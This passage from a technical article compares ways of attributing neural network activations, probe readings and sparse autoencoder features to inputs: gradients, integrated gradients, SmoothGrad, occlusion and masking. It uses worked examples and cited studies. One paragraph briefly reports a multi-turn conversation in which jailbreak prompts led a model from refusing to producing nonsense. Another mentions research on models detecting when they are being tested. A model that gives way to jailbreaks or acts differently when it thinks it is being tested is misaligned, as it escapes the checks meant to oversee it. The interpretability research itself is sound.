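The definitions would include different pixels. Occlusion includes a pixel if replacing it changes the activation, even where the slope is zero. For the capped unit at (1, 0.5), covering input 1 lowers the activation by 0.5, but both derivatives are zero, so a gradient-based field would be empty there. Occlusion can also miss pixels that a gradient-based field includes. Suppose an active unit computes 1 + x₁ − x₂ from two adjacent pixels of equal brightness. The derivatives are 1 and −1, so the gradient-based field includes both pixels, but covering them with a grey patch leaves the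 activation at 1. Zhou and colleagues' random patches make exact cancellation unlikely, but opposite effects inside one patch can still partly cancel.

Researchers still use the gradient-based version. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) applies it to a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and uses attention to exchange information between all of them. A unit's theoretical receptive field therefore soon covers the whole image, so the architecture alone is little guide to what the unit depends on. The study computed the gradient of a central group of units in each layer with respect to the pixels. The resulting maps looked alike in all layers before training, but after training they were progressively broader in higher layers.

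### Probe readings and sparse autoencoder features

A linear probe outputs a weighted sum of a layer's activations plus a constant, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b. Its gradient map is therefore the same weighted sum of the units' gradient maps, and its occlusion map is the same weighted sum of their occlusion maps. A researcher who has stored the layer's activations for every occluded run can draw an occlusion map for a probe trained later without running the network again.

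A sparse autoencoder feature works in almost the same way, with a ReLU or similar threshold at the end. But some autoencoders keep only the strongest activations, so covering a region can switch a feature off just because other features became stronger. Using the feature's pre-activation instead avoids this problem.

A linear probe has the same slope everywhere, so attribution methods must give the same scores for the step from the layer to the probe's output. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) trained such a probe on 32,768 sparse autoencoder features from the small language model GPT-2. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave the same scores as SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value. The study treats this match as a sanity check and adds a second probe, with its own hidden layer, to compare the methods where their scores can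 differ. If two methods trace a linear probe's output back to different network inputs, the difference must come from the layers below the probe.

Because of those lower layers, a feature can be active in one part of an image in response to evidence in another. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) studied features in the image encoder of CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and captions. One feature, labelled "Despair", was most active at a patch of bare floor. Attribution traced that activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Looking at the most active patch, as is usual, would have suggested that the feature detects floors.

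Han, Kim and Kwak inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand, and they acknowledge that the labelling was subjective. Mismatches between the most active patches and the attributed evidence were rare before layer 9 and rose to about 14 per cent at layer 22. All the mismatches before layer 9 involved the class token, an extra vector that summarises the image and has no location in it.

Han, Kim and Kwak also compared gradients with perturbation for these features, using an insertion test. They started from a blank canvas, added image patches in the order each method ranked them, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. The methods included plain gradients, integrated gradients, KernelSHAP (which hides groups of patches and re-runs the network) and AttnLRP (a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention). AttnLRP performed best. *From Local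 to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) reports the comparison again, with integrated gradients close behind AttnLRP. Ranking patches by the feature's own activation generally did worse than ranking them by attribution.

Two backward-pass methods beat KernelSHAP, which is a little surprising because the test, like KernelSHAP, alters the image. One possible reason is that an image divided into hundreds of patches has too many possible groups of patches to run them all, so KernelSHAP samples them and its scores are noisy estimates. The test also favors methods that find which patches are enough to restore a feature on an otherwise empty canvas, which is different from measuring the effect of covering one patch of a complete photograph. The 2025 paper called its approach "Causal Feature Explanation". The 2026 paper kept the abbreviation but changed "Causal" to "Concept-Anchored",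 and Kim and colleagues say there that they do not claim formal causal identification.

The input elements of a map can themselves be hidden features. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses gradients to link a class-token feature to the individual patch features that support it. A map of where a feature is active does not show which aspect of the evidence the feature encodes, so the paper then alters features and reconstructs an image from the result.

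### Tracing a language model's internal state to its prompt

In a language model, the input elements are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network represents each token as an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A gradient method gives each number a score, and the researcher usually adds up these scores to get one score per token.

Removing a token is harder than covering part of a photograph, because deleting it shifts all the later tokens and replacing it requires a neutral substitute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) studies a model trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask's embedding already means "no information here" and serves as the baseline for integrated gradients. Models trained to predict the next token have no such substitute, and a zero embedding or a padding token is off-distribution for them. The study explains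 output scores, but the same difficulty applies to explaining any value read from a hidden layer.

Perhaps for this reason, recent work on hidden states in language models relies heavily on gradients. Numerical comparisons between gradients and token removal for the same feature or probe reading are hard to find. Han, Kim and Kwak left extending their method to text for later research.

The basic calculation again uses the chain rule. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026), which concerns clinical language models, takes sparse autoencoder features already identified as important and multiplies each feature's derivative with respect to the hidden layer by the hidden layer's derivative with respect to the token embeddings. The resulting token scores combine what caused the features with how much those features mattered.

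*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) explains a whole group of directions in a layer at once. Its readout is the cosine similarity to the activation being explained, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. This similarity is already at its maximum on the original text, so a plain gradient would be zero for every token. The squared distance caused the same problem for the Atari agents. The study avoids the problem by using integrated gradients, with ten copies of the input vectors scaled from 0.1 to 1.

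The method still misses tokens that matter. One example in the study is an induction head, a part of the attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves the token that followed it. On a text of the form "A B … A", the scores highlight only B, although all three tokens play a role. Without the first A there would be no match to find, so a removal test should show that it matters. The published scores also add up to 1 for every text, so they don't show whether the dependence on the prompt is strong or weak.

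Another approach uses neither gradients nor removal. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear probes to recognise which relation a model was recalling, such as the "child" relation just before the model names an actor's son. The best probes, which read the contributions of individual attention heads, were about 90 per cent accurate at choosing among five relations. Because each head's contribution is an attention-weighted sum over earlier token positions and the probe is linear, the probe's score splits exactly into one share per position, called the TokenScore.

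Although the TokenScores add up exactly to the probe's reading, a token's score can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a head gives 75 per cent of its attention to a token with value 4 and 25 per cent to a token with value −2, and the probe multiplies the result by 2. The reading is 2 × (3 − 0.5) = 5, and the TokenScores are 6 and −1. If we remove the first token, all the attention goes to the second and the reading becomes −4, a fall of 9 rather than 6. Earlier layers may also have moved information from other tokens into a position before the head reads it. Popovič and Färber note that their scores explain the probe's decision and not the language model's internal computation.

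A probe and an output can depend on different parts of the input. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) examines which words make a model treat a prompt as a test. It forces the model to answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and applies integrated gradients to the difference between the two answers' scores. The resulting map explains the model's answer, and the map for a middle-layer probe of the same property could be different.

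*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) measured how far a probe's score can diverge from the score of the next token. It traced both scores back to sparse features inside the model, then switched off the features that appeared in only one of the two explanations. Switching off the probe's features lowered its score but usually didn't change the generated token. When the token's features were switched off instead, the generated token changed in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, with almost no effect on the probe's score.

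In a long conversation, scores for every token are too many to read. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained sparse autoencoders on activations averaged over a whole turn. To score the influence of one feature on another, they multiplied the first feature's activation by the gradient of the second's pre-activation. This is gradient times input, with a hidden feature as the input. In one 14-turn conversation, a model went from refusing a request to producing repetitive nonsense. They traced a feature for repetitive text back to one for jailbreak prompts (attempts to override safety rules), and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns.

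Der and colleagues also wrote a 12-paragraph system prompt and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. Compared with a neutral question, each raised its paragraph's share of the attribution by only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. A multiplication problem raised the mathematics paragraph's share from 6.2 to 7.0 per cent, while the paragraph on the model's identity had 20.2 per cent even for the neutral question. A reader who saw only the raw shares for the multiplication problem would have picked the wrong paragraph. The scores predicted the direction of change almost perfectly in 36,000 interventions, but those interventions altered hidden features, not the text of the prompts.

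Adding tokens can be as informative as removing them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) injects tokens into text to test whether the tokens alone activate features that seem to mark reasoning. It also measures how much of each feature's total activation falls on its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30 and 78 per cent of the features had more than half of their activation on those tokens. By itself, this measurement shows where a feature is active, as when the "Despair" feature was most active on a floor, but not whether particular words are enough to activate it.

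## What does gradient saliency miss?

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, so a correctly computed gradient map can still leave out an input that the readout depends on. For the capped unit at (1, 0.5), both derivatives were zero, although removing the first input would have halved the activation.

### Saturation

A function can saturate gradually, without a hard cap. Sarpong and Commey use f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from zero and then levels off just below 1. At x = 1 its value is 0.993, which would fall to zero if x were set to zero. The slope at x = 1 is only 5e^(−5), or about 0.034, and gradient times input is the same because x is 1.

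The effect of saturation on a map depends on where in the network it occurs. If only the last step of the readout saturates, every derivative shrinks by the same factor, and the map looks the same once rescaled for display. For example, the gradient of a class probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds, so at p = 0.999 its values are about a thousand times smaller but keep their proportions. Very small gradients are still a practical problem. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out that the gradient of the training loss is close to zero on confidently classified images, so noise from training can easily dominate it.

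Saturation below the readout is a more serious problem because it can change how the inputs are ranked. Suppose a readout is f(x₁) + 0.1x₂ and both inputs are 1. The derivatives are 0.034 and 0.1, so a gradient map ranks the second input about three times as high as the first. But removing the first input lowers the readout by 0.993, and removing the second lowers it by 0.1.

Integrated gradients fixes the problem in this example because it averages the slope of f between 0 and 1, which gives 0.993. A researcher has to sample the slope at enough points, though, because most of the rise happens close to zero. Ten evenly spaced points from 0.1 to 1 give a score of 0.77, while ten points at the middle of each interval give 0.98. If the scores don't add up to r(x) − r(b), as completeness requires, the researcher needs more points.

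### Inactive units

A ReLU unit also has a derivative of zero when its incoming sum is negative. For example, at (1, 1), the unit h = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) has a sum of −1, so its output and both derivatives are zero. But only the second input keeps the output at zero. If x₂ were 0, the sum and h would both be 1.

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the activation | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
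| Occlusion, zero baseline | 0 | −1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gradient of the pre-activation | 1 | −2 |

The gradient map of a silent unit's activation is blank, so it can't show what suppressed the unit. This matters particularly for sparse autoencoder features, which are designed to be silent on most inputs. If a feature for dogs' faces doesn't respond to a photograph of a dog, its gradient map can't show why.

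Using the pre-activation as the readout solves the problem for the unit itself, but not for silent units between it and the input. If the readout is 5 − h, removing input 2 lowers it from 5 to 4, but the derivatives for both inputs are zero because the backward pass stops at h. SmoothGrad does better because its noise pushes the sum at h above zero in about 19 per cent of the noisy copies. Its scores have the right signs, but their size depends on the amount of noise.

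### Noise and shattered gradients

Gradient maps of image networks often look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested that this happens because the derivative fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually changed an image into a copy with added noise too faint for a person to see. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably.

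A function's derivative can vary widely while its value stays close to a straight line. An example adapted from Srinivas and Fleuret's appendix is r(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), which never differs from x by more than 0.01, but whose derivative swings between −9 and 11. At x = 1 the derivative is 6.6, although removing the input lowers the readout by only 1.008. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.01 gives almost exactly 1.

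In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues explain how depth can produce such fluctuations. They plotted the derivative of networks that take a single number as input, at 256 points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the plot resembled a random walk, in which neighbouring values are close. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

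The explanation lies in the paths through the network. The derivative is a sum over all the paths from the input to the output, and a path counts only if every ReLU unit on it is active. In Balduzzi and colleagues' analysis, a typical input activates half the units in each layer, and two typical inputs have a quarter of the units in common. Only half of the units active for the first input are therefore active for the second, so the share of paths they have in common halves with every layer. The correlation between the two derivatives after L layers is

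1 / 2^L

which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

Residual networks are much less affected because their skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the ReLUs. When such a network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's incoming sums to a standard range, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Balduzzi and colleagues' formula predicts a typical correlation of 0.1 after 100 layers, or 0.7 if the network scales each layer's contribution down to a tenth.

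These results apply to untrained networks with random weights. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns, but do not settle how training and shattering affect each other. Smilkov and colleagues' fluctuating pixel is more direct evidence about trained networks, although it is only one example. Such sensitivity also makes gradient maps easy to manipulate. Sarpong and Commey cite two studies that altered the gradient map almost at will by making barely visible changes to images, while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged.

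### What SmoothGrad repairs

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input to even out such fluctuations. For an image classifier, Smilkov and colleagues found that the maps looked best when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values. Using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of plain gradients and integrated gradients, especially when the object was on a uniform background.

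They made these judgements by eye and acknowledged that they had no correct map to compare against. They also said that the scattered pixels in a plain gradient map might really be important to the network, in which case smoothing would hide pixels that matter.

Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, replaced the upper left corner of every training image with random pixels, so that the corner contained no information about the label, and trained a network on the result. Its accuracy hardly changed, but its gradient maps were still nonzero in the corner. They concluded that gradient maps can be inaccurate. The experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion, because training needn't reduce a network's response to useless pixels to exactly zero, and if the score changes slightly with the corner, a nonzero derivative is correct. It does show that a pixel can be bright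 in a gradient map without carrying any information about the right answer.

More recent evidence suggests that the grain reflects a real property of the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that were identical except for the sharpness of the ReLU's corner, and computed the maps the same way for each. They measured the grain with expected frequency, a statistic that is high when a map varies a lot between neighbouring pixels. On all three main datasets, with ten training runs each, sharper corners produced grainier maps on average.

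On this view, SmoothGrad gives a clean map because it explains the readout averaged over nearby inputs rather than the readout itself. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the resulting difference in expected frequency the explanation gap. Their experiments used ReLU image networks, so they don't show how large the gap is for transformers, which usually have smoother nonlinear functions and always have skip connections.

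Whether the gap matters depends on the size of the changes a researcher cares about. In the sine example, the smoothed derivative is worse at describing the effect of an extremely small change but much better at predicting the effect of removing the input. In a related result cited by Sarpong and Commey, Yeh and colleagues found that averaging a map over nearby inputs makes it more stable and, under certain conditions, no worse at predicting how the readout responds to a chosen set of perturbations.

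SmoothGrad also introduces an error. Adding noise to a white pixel pushes it beyond the brightest permitted value about half the time, so the method collects derivatives at images that can't exist. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise left in the saliency maps to these samples. It measures this part by the probability that a noisy value leaves the permitted range, and reports probabilities as high as 12.62 per cent. To correct the error, it adapts the sampling to the values of the input.

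### Gradients that don't affect behaviour

A classifier computes its probabilities by exponentiating each raw score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that this amount can be any function g of the image. Adding g changes the gradient of every raw score by the gradient of g, but the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient do not change.

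Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of x₁ and "cat" a score of 0. Adding 10x₂ to both scores gives a second network with the same probabilities on every input. The gradient of the dog score is (1, 0) in the first network and (1, 10) in the second, so the second network's saliency map is brightest at x₂, even though x₂ has no effect on the classification.

Occlusion has the same problem. With x₂ = 1 and a zero baseline, covering the second input lowers the second network's dog score by 10 without changing any probability. The readout causes the error in both maps, and a readout in which g cancels corrects it. The log-odds and the difference between the two scores are such readouts, and each has a gradient of (1, 0) in either network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against maps based on raw scores. They also recommend that researchers who test a map by deleting pixels measure the change in probability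 or accuracy.

Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that the gradients of ordinary classifiers show recognisable objects because the classifiers' raw scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. The gradient would then show how to make an image more typical of its class.

To test this, they trained four image classifiers. The first had a penalty that made its implicit model of the images more accurate, the second had a penalty that made it less accurate, the third had a penalty on large gradients, and the fourth had no penalty. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the average colour and measured how much accuracy each classifier kept. The gradients of the first and third classifiers were best at identifying unimportant pixels, and those of the second were worst. The gradients of the first and third even identified which pixels were unimportant to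 the fourth better than its own gradients did.

That last result is a problem for plain gradient maps, since another network's gradients accounted for a network's response to deletion better than its own gradients did. It is weaker support for the hypothesis, because the penalty on large gradients worked about as well as the one aimed at modelling images. Smoother gradients alone might therefore explain the improvement.

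The argument carries over to hidden units only partly. Adding g(x) to one unit's activation normally changes the output, unless the later layers do not use the addition or cancel it. Many transformers cancel one kind of addition because they apply layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the activation vector, before each attention or feed-forward step and again before the output. Adding the same g(x) to every entry of the vector passed between layers would therefore leave the output unchanged but alter the gradient map of any single entry.

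The map is accurate as an explanation of the unit itself, because the unit's activation does vary with g. But a researcher who treats the map as evidence about the network's behaviour is making an error, because explaining that behaviour also requires ∂y/∂h, the effect of the unit on the output.

### Randomising the weights

A map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the output to the input, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

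| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the outline of the object remains | Signs change, but the outline of the object remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but the object still stands out |

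Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. It averages the derivatives over each feature map and uses the averages as weights for combining the feature maps into a coarse heatmap.

Guided backpropagation, the clearest failure in the two tests, differs from gradient saliency in its backward pass. Both methods block the signal at inactive ReLUs, but guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals at active ones. Suppose the readout is h₁ − h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are active ReLU units that copy inputs 1 and 2. The gradient is (1, −1), but guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), so its map omits the input that lowers the readout. Guided backpropagation's failure on the tests is not evidence against the plain gradient, which passed both.

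Kim, Koo and colleagues proposed a stricter version called Rectified Gradient, which lets a signal through only where the product of the activation and the derivative is among the largest in its layer. They typically kept the top 2 per cent. The maps have almost no background noise, but they don't show the readout's derivative either.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results because both multiply by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors and found that the image still dominated the result, especially for handwritten digits, where the background is zero. When the maps kept their signs, the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but maps of absolute values still looked alike. Sarpong and Commey's summary table lists both methods as passing, which is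 true only of signed maps.

A network's architecture can also produce a convincing outline in a saliency map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random filter, followed by a ReLU and a sum. In a uniform area of the image, the same units are active around every pixel, so every pixel has the same derivative. The pattern of active units changes at an edge, which changes the derivative, so the map resembles the output of an edge detector.

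*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. In its experiments, separate networks were trained to label different objects in the same picture. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps for the trained networks looked visibly different from its maps for a network with random weights. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this modified test. Testing on pictures with only one prominent object may therefore make guided backpropagation seem less sensitive to the weights than it is.

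*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that maps from methods with an unmodified backward pass change when the network's weights are randomised, but found that the results depend on how the researcher draws the random weights. It suggested that randomisation may make the network's function less smooth and so add noise to the gradients. If so, a map may change partly because it has become noisier, so a large change isn't clear evidence that the original map was informative.

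The tests are still used on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a vision transformer that produces its own saliency maps, and found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. This shows only that the maps depend on the weights, which isn't enough to support the paper's interpretation that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result also doesn't cover gradient saliency, because the model produced the maps itself.

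Gradient saliency can pass a weight-randomisation test while missing everything described above, because the zero derivative of a saturated unit and the grain in a noisy map both depend on the weights. A hidden unit's map doesn't depend on the layers above the unit, so randomising those layers should leave the map unchanged, and the test has to start at the unit's own layer and work down.

### What integrated gradients leaves open

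Integrated gradients recovers the effect of a saturated input, but it doesn't necessarily reveal what silences a unit.

The unit h = max(0, x₁ − 2x₂) at (1, 1) is again a useful example. With a zero baseline, both inputs grow together, so the sum is never positive and the derivatives are zero along the whole path. Other baselines and paths give other scores:

| Baseline and path | Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum |
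|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), both inputs together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0), input 1 first, then input 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, 0), input 2 first, then input 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), straight line | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The last row matches the occlusion scores because the first input keeps its actual value throughout. However, a researcher would choose that baseline only if they already suspected the second input.

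With images, a pixel that equals its baseline always gets a score of zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as zero and used as the baseline, the map will never highlight the ball, however much the network relies on it. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a zero baseline and an average-image baseline gave scores with opposite signs for most features of the same input. They count this disagreement as a failure only if a study doesn't state its baseline or presents its scores as the only correct ones.

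The straight line is also one of several possible paths. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives that adapt to the network's gradients, gradually sharpen a blurred image, or follow images from a generative model. The first three rows of the table use the same baseline and all satisfy completeness, but only the second shows that input 2 suppresses the unit.

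## What does occlusion miss?

An occlusion score measures the exact effect of replacing one part of the input while leaving the rest in place. That part can still matter even if this particular replacement has no effect. The score can also include effects caused by the new content rather than by the loss of the original.

### Redundant inputs

When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, either one is enough to bring the unit h = min(1, x₁ + x₂) to its cap of 1. Setting only one of them to zero leaves h at 1, so both occlusion scores are 0, even though h falls to 0 when both inputs are set to zero together. Both derivatives are also 0, so gradient saliency misses the unit's dependence on these inputs too. Photographs contain many features that are redundant in this way. For example, a unit that responds to any wheel will keep responding to a car if the patch hides only one of its wheels.

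The Shapley value, which averages an input's effect over the orders of removal, is 0.5 for each input, because removing one input changes nothing and then removing the other lowers h by 1. The unit h = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ has the same Shapley values, so these scores alone wouldn't reveal the redundancy. But removing a single input from that unit lowers h by 0.5, so a researcher can tell the two units apart by comparing Shapley values with ordinary occlusion scores.

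Exact Shapley values require the readout for every group of inputs, and n inputs form 2ⁿ groups. A 224 by 224 image cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels has 196 patches and about 10⁵⁹ groups. In practice, researchers sample random orders of the patches. Each order takes 196 forward passes, the same number as an occlusion map with non-overlapping patches, so a hundred orders take 19,600.

Random masks are another way to test groups. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) runs the network on many randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, weighting each by the network's score on its copy. Suppose we add a third input that the capped unit ignores, and the masks keep each input independently half of the time. The average activation is 1 over the masks that keep input 1, 1 over those that keep input 2, and 0.75 over those that keep the unused input. The unused input scores lower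 than the other two but well above zero, so only the differences within such a map are informative. If we subtract from each input's score the average activation over the masks that hide it, the scores become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

The weight can be any number computed from the masked run. *Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, 2021) uses the similarity between the detection to be explained and the objects that the detector finds in the masked image. The weight could also be the similarity between two hidden-layer vectors.

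More recent methods search for the best group directly. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that scoring regions one step at a time can miss evidence that is useful only in combination. A greedy search repeatedly adds the region that raises the readout most. Ranking 64 regions this way takes 2,080 forward passes, and the search can still miss the best group of eight among more than four billion possible groups of that size.

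The TRACE method samples fixed-size groups of regions, keeps the highest-scoring groups, and samples their regions more often in the next round. On RePOPE, a benchmark for vision-language models that report objects not in the picture, applying one TRACE mask to each image corrected 94 per cent of the cases for one model and 96 per cent for another. The masks therefore change the answer, but part of the change could come from the masking itself.

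### Inputs that already match the baseline

The unit h = max(0, 1 − x) responds to darkness, so a black pixel (x = 0) gives it an activation of 1. Replacing the pixel with zero changes nothing, so the occlusion score is 0, even though the unit is active only because the pixel is black. The derivative is −1, so gradient saliency detects the dependence that occlusion misses.

A white baseline gives an occlusion score of 1, so running the network with both black and white patches avoids the problem for this unit, but doubles the number of runs. No single colour works for every image. For example, the brain scans in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) already contain black patches, which the paper's black masks leave unchanged.

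Blur has a less obvious version of the same problem. A blur that reaches ten pixels in each direction has no effect on a pixel in the middle of a large black disc, because all its neighbours are black too. The occlusion map would then show only the disc's rim, even for a unit that responds to the dark interior.

### Patch size

Consider a row of six pixels, all with the value 1, and the readout

r = min(1, x₂ + x₃) + 0.5x₅ − 0.5x₆

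Pixels 2 and 3 are redundant, pixels 5 and 6 have opposite effects, and pixels 1 and 4 have none. With zero as the baseline, patches of three widths give these occlusion scores:

| Patch starts at pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel wide | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Two pixels wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | n/a |
| Three pixels wide | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | n/a | n/a |

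The narrowest patch misses the redundant pair completely. A two-pixel patch finds it, but gives a score of 0 when it covers pixels 5 and 6, because their effects cancel. The widest patch gives the same score at its first two positions, so it can't show whether pixel 1 or pixel 4 contributes anything.

No width is right for the whole row, and Ancona and colleagues showed the same problem in photographs using grey squares. Cutting the image along its visible boundaries doesn't solve this problem either. Gu and colleagues found that coarse regions made the early part of a search more stable, but combined parts of an object with fragments of background. A sensible precaution is to draw the map at several sizes and trust a blank area only if it stays blank at all of them.

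### What a grey square adds

A plain square adds four straight edges and a flat surface to the image, and hidden units may respond to them. Suppose a readout is the sum of two units. On the original photograph, the first unit responds to a dog's nose with an activation of 2, and the second, which responds to straight edges, has an activation of 0. A grey square over the nose lowers the first unit to 0 and raises the second to 1.5, so the readout falls by only 0.5, although the nose contributed 2. The same square over plain grass raises the readout by 1.5, giving a score of −1.5, which wrongly suggests that the grass was suppressing the readout.

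Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much such additions distort a classifier's predictions, and called this distortion missingness bias. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, in random order or in order of salience. They painted the removed patches black for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, because it needs a full grid. ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, can process an incomplete set of patches, so they dropped the removed patches' tokens before the first attention layer.

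Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were mostly unrelated to the photograph. With half blacked out, they shifted toward a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which suggests that the network was classifying the pattern of black squares. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction, and when it didn't, the new label was still related to the old one.

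ResNet-50's predictions also flipped quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first. They took this as a sign of bias, since those patches should contain little evidence. The inference isn't conclusive, because they ranked the patches with a saliency map of ResNet-50, and such a map can miss important inputs. However, ViT-S mostly kept its predictions when the same patches were removed, which shows that the remaining patches still contained enough evidence for the label.

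In the main comparison, both the architecture and the method of removing patches differ. To separate their effects, Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with patches painted black. ViT-S was still much less biased than ResNet-50, but more biased than when they dropped the tokens, so both the architecture and the removal method matter.

Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel instead of black made little difference for ResNet-50. Patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide all produced the bias, though it was weaker with the widest. Training on images with half the patches missing largely removed the bias, but the resulting explanations describe the retrained network, not the original.

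The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same photographs with eight mask colours and compared the patches it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the lists for two colours overlapped barely more than random lists would. When they blacked out the top patches from four rankings, one of them random, ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate for all four.

These experiments hid much more of the image than an ordinary occlusion map does. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels is about 0.5 per cent of a 224 by 224 photograph, so hiding one probably distorts the network's behaviour less. But the change in the readout is also smaller, and the experiments don't show what share of it comes from the patch's edges. They also measured only class predictions, and a hidden unit that detects edges could respond to a single patch even if the predicted class stayed the same.

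Dropping tokens relies on the network being able to ignore a missing patch, and it works only for whole tokens. It also removes the activations at the dropped position, so a researcher studying internal states has to take the readout from a remaining token.

Sridhar and colleagues tried to correct the bias at the output. They measured it by comparing how often a model predicts each class on masked and on unmasked inputs. If a model calls half of the unmasked scans healthy but 90 per cent of the masked ones, the bias is

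0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

In one example, a vision transformer correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan, but classified the scan as healthy when researchers masked irrelevant regions and left the tumour visible.

To correct the bias that masking introduces, MCal replaces the vector of raw class scores z with Wz + b. It chooses the matrix W and the vector b so that the model's predictions on masked inputs match its predictions on the complete ones. For two classes, it fits only six numbers. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal consistently reduced the bias and often did better than retraining the whole model.

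The measure of bias depends only on class frequencies, so it can miss errors. A model that called every healthy scan diseased and every diseased scan healthy would have no measured bias if both classes were equally common. Sridhar and colleagues also checked accuracy, which didn't fall after the correction. But MCal can't repair an occlusion map of a hidden unit, because it changes only the final scores, not the activations inside the network.

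### Removing a word

Occluding words in text has the same problem as covering part of an image with a grey square. Deleting "not" from "the film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing the word with a mask token leaves a visible gap, and replacing it with "very" adds a claim that wasn't in the review.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways of removing a token. They trained the language models BERT and RoBERTa on two classification tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), with ten training runs each. They removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and recorded the fall in accuracy. All five methods removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy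 between methods comes from how the tokens were removed.

| Method | What happens to the token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Other tokens can't read it | Among the best two |
| Mask token | A special token takes its place | Among the best two |
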